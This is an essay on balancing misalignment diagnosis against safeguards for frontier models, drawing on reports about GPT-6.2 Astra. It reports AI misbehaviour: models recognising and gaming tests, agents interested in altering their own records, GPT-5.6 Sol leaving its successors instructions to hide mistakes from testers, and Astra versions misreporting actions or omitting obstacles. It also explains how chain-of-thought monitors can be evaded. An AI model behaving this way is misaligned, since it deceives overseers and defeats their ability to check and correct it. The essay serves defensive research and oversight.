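When two models score equally on alignment tests, the score is weaker evidence of alignment for the model that recognises more of the tests. OpenAI therefore had a less informative diagnosis than it had for GPT-6 Astra, and it was right to rely more on safeguards. But some of those safeguards depended on the model's written reasoning, as the diagnosis did, and had weakened for the same reason. The more dependable protections were isolation, limits on permissions, and monitors that check actions or internal activity. A customer who gives the model broad access to a computer may have few of these protections.

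Withholding the model would also have meant giving up its benefits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so holding back its successor would have avoided only the risk that the new model added. The release was reasonable if the main danger was careless behaviour like that of earlier models, but OpenAI had much less evidence about any motive that the model could hide.

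The two decisions also point to an awkward incentive. A company that always releases the models that pass tests will tend to favour models that notice when they are being tested, along with models that really are better behaved. OpenAI held back a model with visible faults, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did well enough on tests while recognising more of them as tests. This is not evidence that Astra conceals a harmful goal.

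OpenAI already has a partial remedy for this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting blocking thresholds. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had published a threshold for release, it would have had to say in advance how much evaluation awareness it would accept.

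### How each investment affects the other

Safeguards make it safer to test what a model would do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI prioritised moving its safety and alignment work to better-protected environments. This was a sensible use of scarce engineering time, because researchers can't responsibly provoke dangerous behaviour until they can contain it.

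The drawback of a safeguard is that it hides what the agent would have done next. If a monitor stops an agent that has just opened a password file, nobody learns whether the agent would have used the password, asked for permission or closed the file. The developer can recover some of this information by copying the situation into a sealed simulation and letting the agent continue there. The developer should also count blocked attempts, because if it counts only completed harm, a better safeguard will make the model seem better behaved even if its behavior has not changed.

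Testers can also switch off one layer of safeguards at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the model's biological risks. Every version with full production safeguards refused to help users evade biological screening, but an early version tested without the separate filters around the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. A team that tested only the finished product would have missed the early version's failure to refuse. This test concerned misuse by people, but a developer could use the same method to see how a model behaves without a barrier that normally restrains it.

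Good records help with both diagnosis and safeguards. Hobbhahn suggests that developers save the logs of every run, including harmless ones for comparison, so that they can try new detection methods on old cases. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts in a form that resists tampering. The Hugging Face agents' interest in altering their own records shows why this precaution is worthwhile.

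### Keeping the evidence out of training

A diagnostic signal can become useless if training rewards the model for changing it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why written reasoning can reveal more than a model's answers. Training may reward a model for keeping signs of bad intent out of its answers, but it puts less pressure on reasoning that nobody grades. If a grader lowers the score for suspicious reasoning, the model may stop planning to misbehave, or it may only stop writing its plans down, and the developer can no longer use the reasoning to tell which happened.

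OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. This is easy to get wrong, and OpenAI accidentally exposed it to graders during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. The company investigated and concluded that the exposure had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

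Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative, because a more capable model may need to write less of it. Transformer reports that UK AISI found Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. A developer can use extra computing power to slow this loss of written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power a "monitorability tax". It helps with both diagnosis and safeguards, since both use the reasoning.

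Staff can also spoil a test without using it in the reward, by retraining a model until it passes. Suppose a test misses 30% of misaligned models, and each retraining leaves the model misaligned but gives it a fresh 30% chance of passing. Over five attempts, the model has an 83% chance of passing at least once, and the final report might mention only the pass.

The usual protection is to keep some tests in reserve. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* recommends two reserved sets. The developer uses the first, which is very different from the training tasks, only once, at the end of the project. The developer uses the second only after the model has stopped scheming in all other tests and held up well under attack. If a reserved test reveals a fault, the developer should look for the cause in the training data or the graders instead of training on the test. The developer then needs a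 fresh test to check the repair.

### Who pays and who checks

Most safeguards protect only the systems of the company that uses them. OpenAI's network perimeter, for example, does nothing to contain a model at Anthropic. But a better method of finding hidden motives can help every developer, including competitors that contributed nothing to it. Each company therefore has reason to spend less on such research than the research is worth to everyone.

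A funder can correct some of this by paying for shared model organisms, independent comparisons of auditing methods, and studies of whether these methods work on real misalignment. Helping a large company build a sandbox it needs anyway would usually achieve less. Companies may also spend too little on safeguards, because outsiders such as Hugging Face bear part of the damage when safeguards fail. Regulators can address that by requiring a minimum standard.

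Developers can share evidence from their incidents too. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, often left instructions for its future versions on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers (Engadget, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Other companies can search their own records for the same pattern with little effort. OpenAI also argues that decisions about how AI development should proceed need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

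Outside auditors could supply some of that evidence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them inside AI companies, with access comparable to the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

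Krywko quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that even a million documents are useless without access to staff who can explain them. But he fears that auditors who work beside those staff will become their friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. A partial answer would be to give auditors fixed terms, pay them from a source the company doesn't control, and let a third party settle disputes over redactions.

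The access and time an auditor needs depend on the claim being checked. An auditor needs permission to attack a safeguard to check it, but checking a diagnosis may require the model's internals, its training data and earlier versions, and permission to retrain it. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. That was long enough to find and report a missing refusal, but a search for a motive that appears only in rare circumstances could take much longer. Qualified people are also scarce, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

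Auditors also disagree about what to examine. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anticipate new problems. An auditor could use samples of real work to check whether test results are representative, and use tests to look for behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in real work.

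### A procedure for dividing the effort

No fixed ratio suits every model, so a developer should decide where the next month of work would reduce its expected loss most. The following steps put the work in a sensible order:

1. List the severe or irreversible harms the model could cause, and assume that it wants to cause them. Build barriers against these first, and have the strongest available model attack them.
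2. Write down the decisions due in the next few months and the results that would change each one. Drop any diagnosis that would change none of them.
3. Pay for work that serves both purposes, such as sealed test environments, complete records, and monitors whose alerts somebody investigates.
4. Direct diagnosis at the risks that barriers leave in place, especially work that nobody can check cheaply. Choose methods that have found a wide range of planted flaws.
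5. Keep some tests and signals out of training, and put someone outside the training team in charge of them.
6. Repeat the process when the model becomes more capable, gains broader access or does something that surprises the staff.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 20 people for this work and a new model that can break into networks. It might begin with 12 people on barriers, four on records and monitoring, and four on diagnosis. If the barriers withstand a month of hard attacks, another month of work by all 12 will probably achieve little, so the company could move five or six of them to diagnosis. If the barriers keep failing, it should keep all 12 people on them. A small firm that uses another company's model to schedule meetings may not need a diagnostic team. It can limit the model's permissions, keep records, and read the provider's published tests.

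### Signs that the split is wrong

A developer has probably put too little into safeguards if it relies mainly on a clean test result to prevent severe harm. Another sign is that staff can explain an agent's reasoning in detail but need hours to stop it. In that case, they should work on stopping it faster before doing more diagnosis. If many diagnostic reports have never changed a decision, then probably either the developer is asking the wrong questions or nobody with authority is willing to act on the answers.

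When engineers do too little diagnosis, they end up making repeated repairs. They block one method, the model finds another way to do the same thing, and nobody knows why it keeps trying. A fault may also return in a later version. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions, and GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These faults may have different causes, but OpenAI would need to find out before assuming one repair will fix both.

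A budget can also look balanced when diagnosis and safeguards depend on the same evidence. If a company reads the chain of thought both to judge a model's motives and to catch its misbehaviour, a model that stops writing down its plans will weaken both efforts. The company can test how much it relies on the chain of thought by removing it from a set of known incidents, then counting how many its other methods still detect and how many its barriers would still stop.
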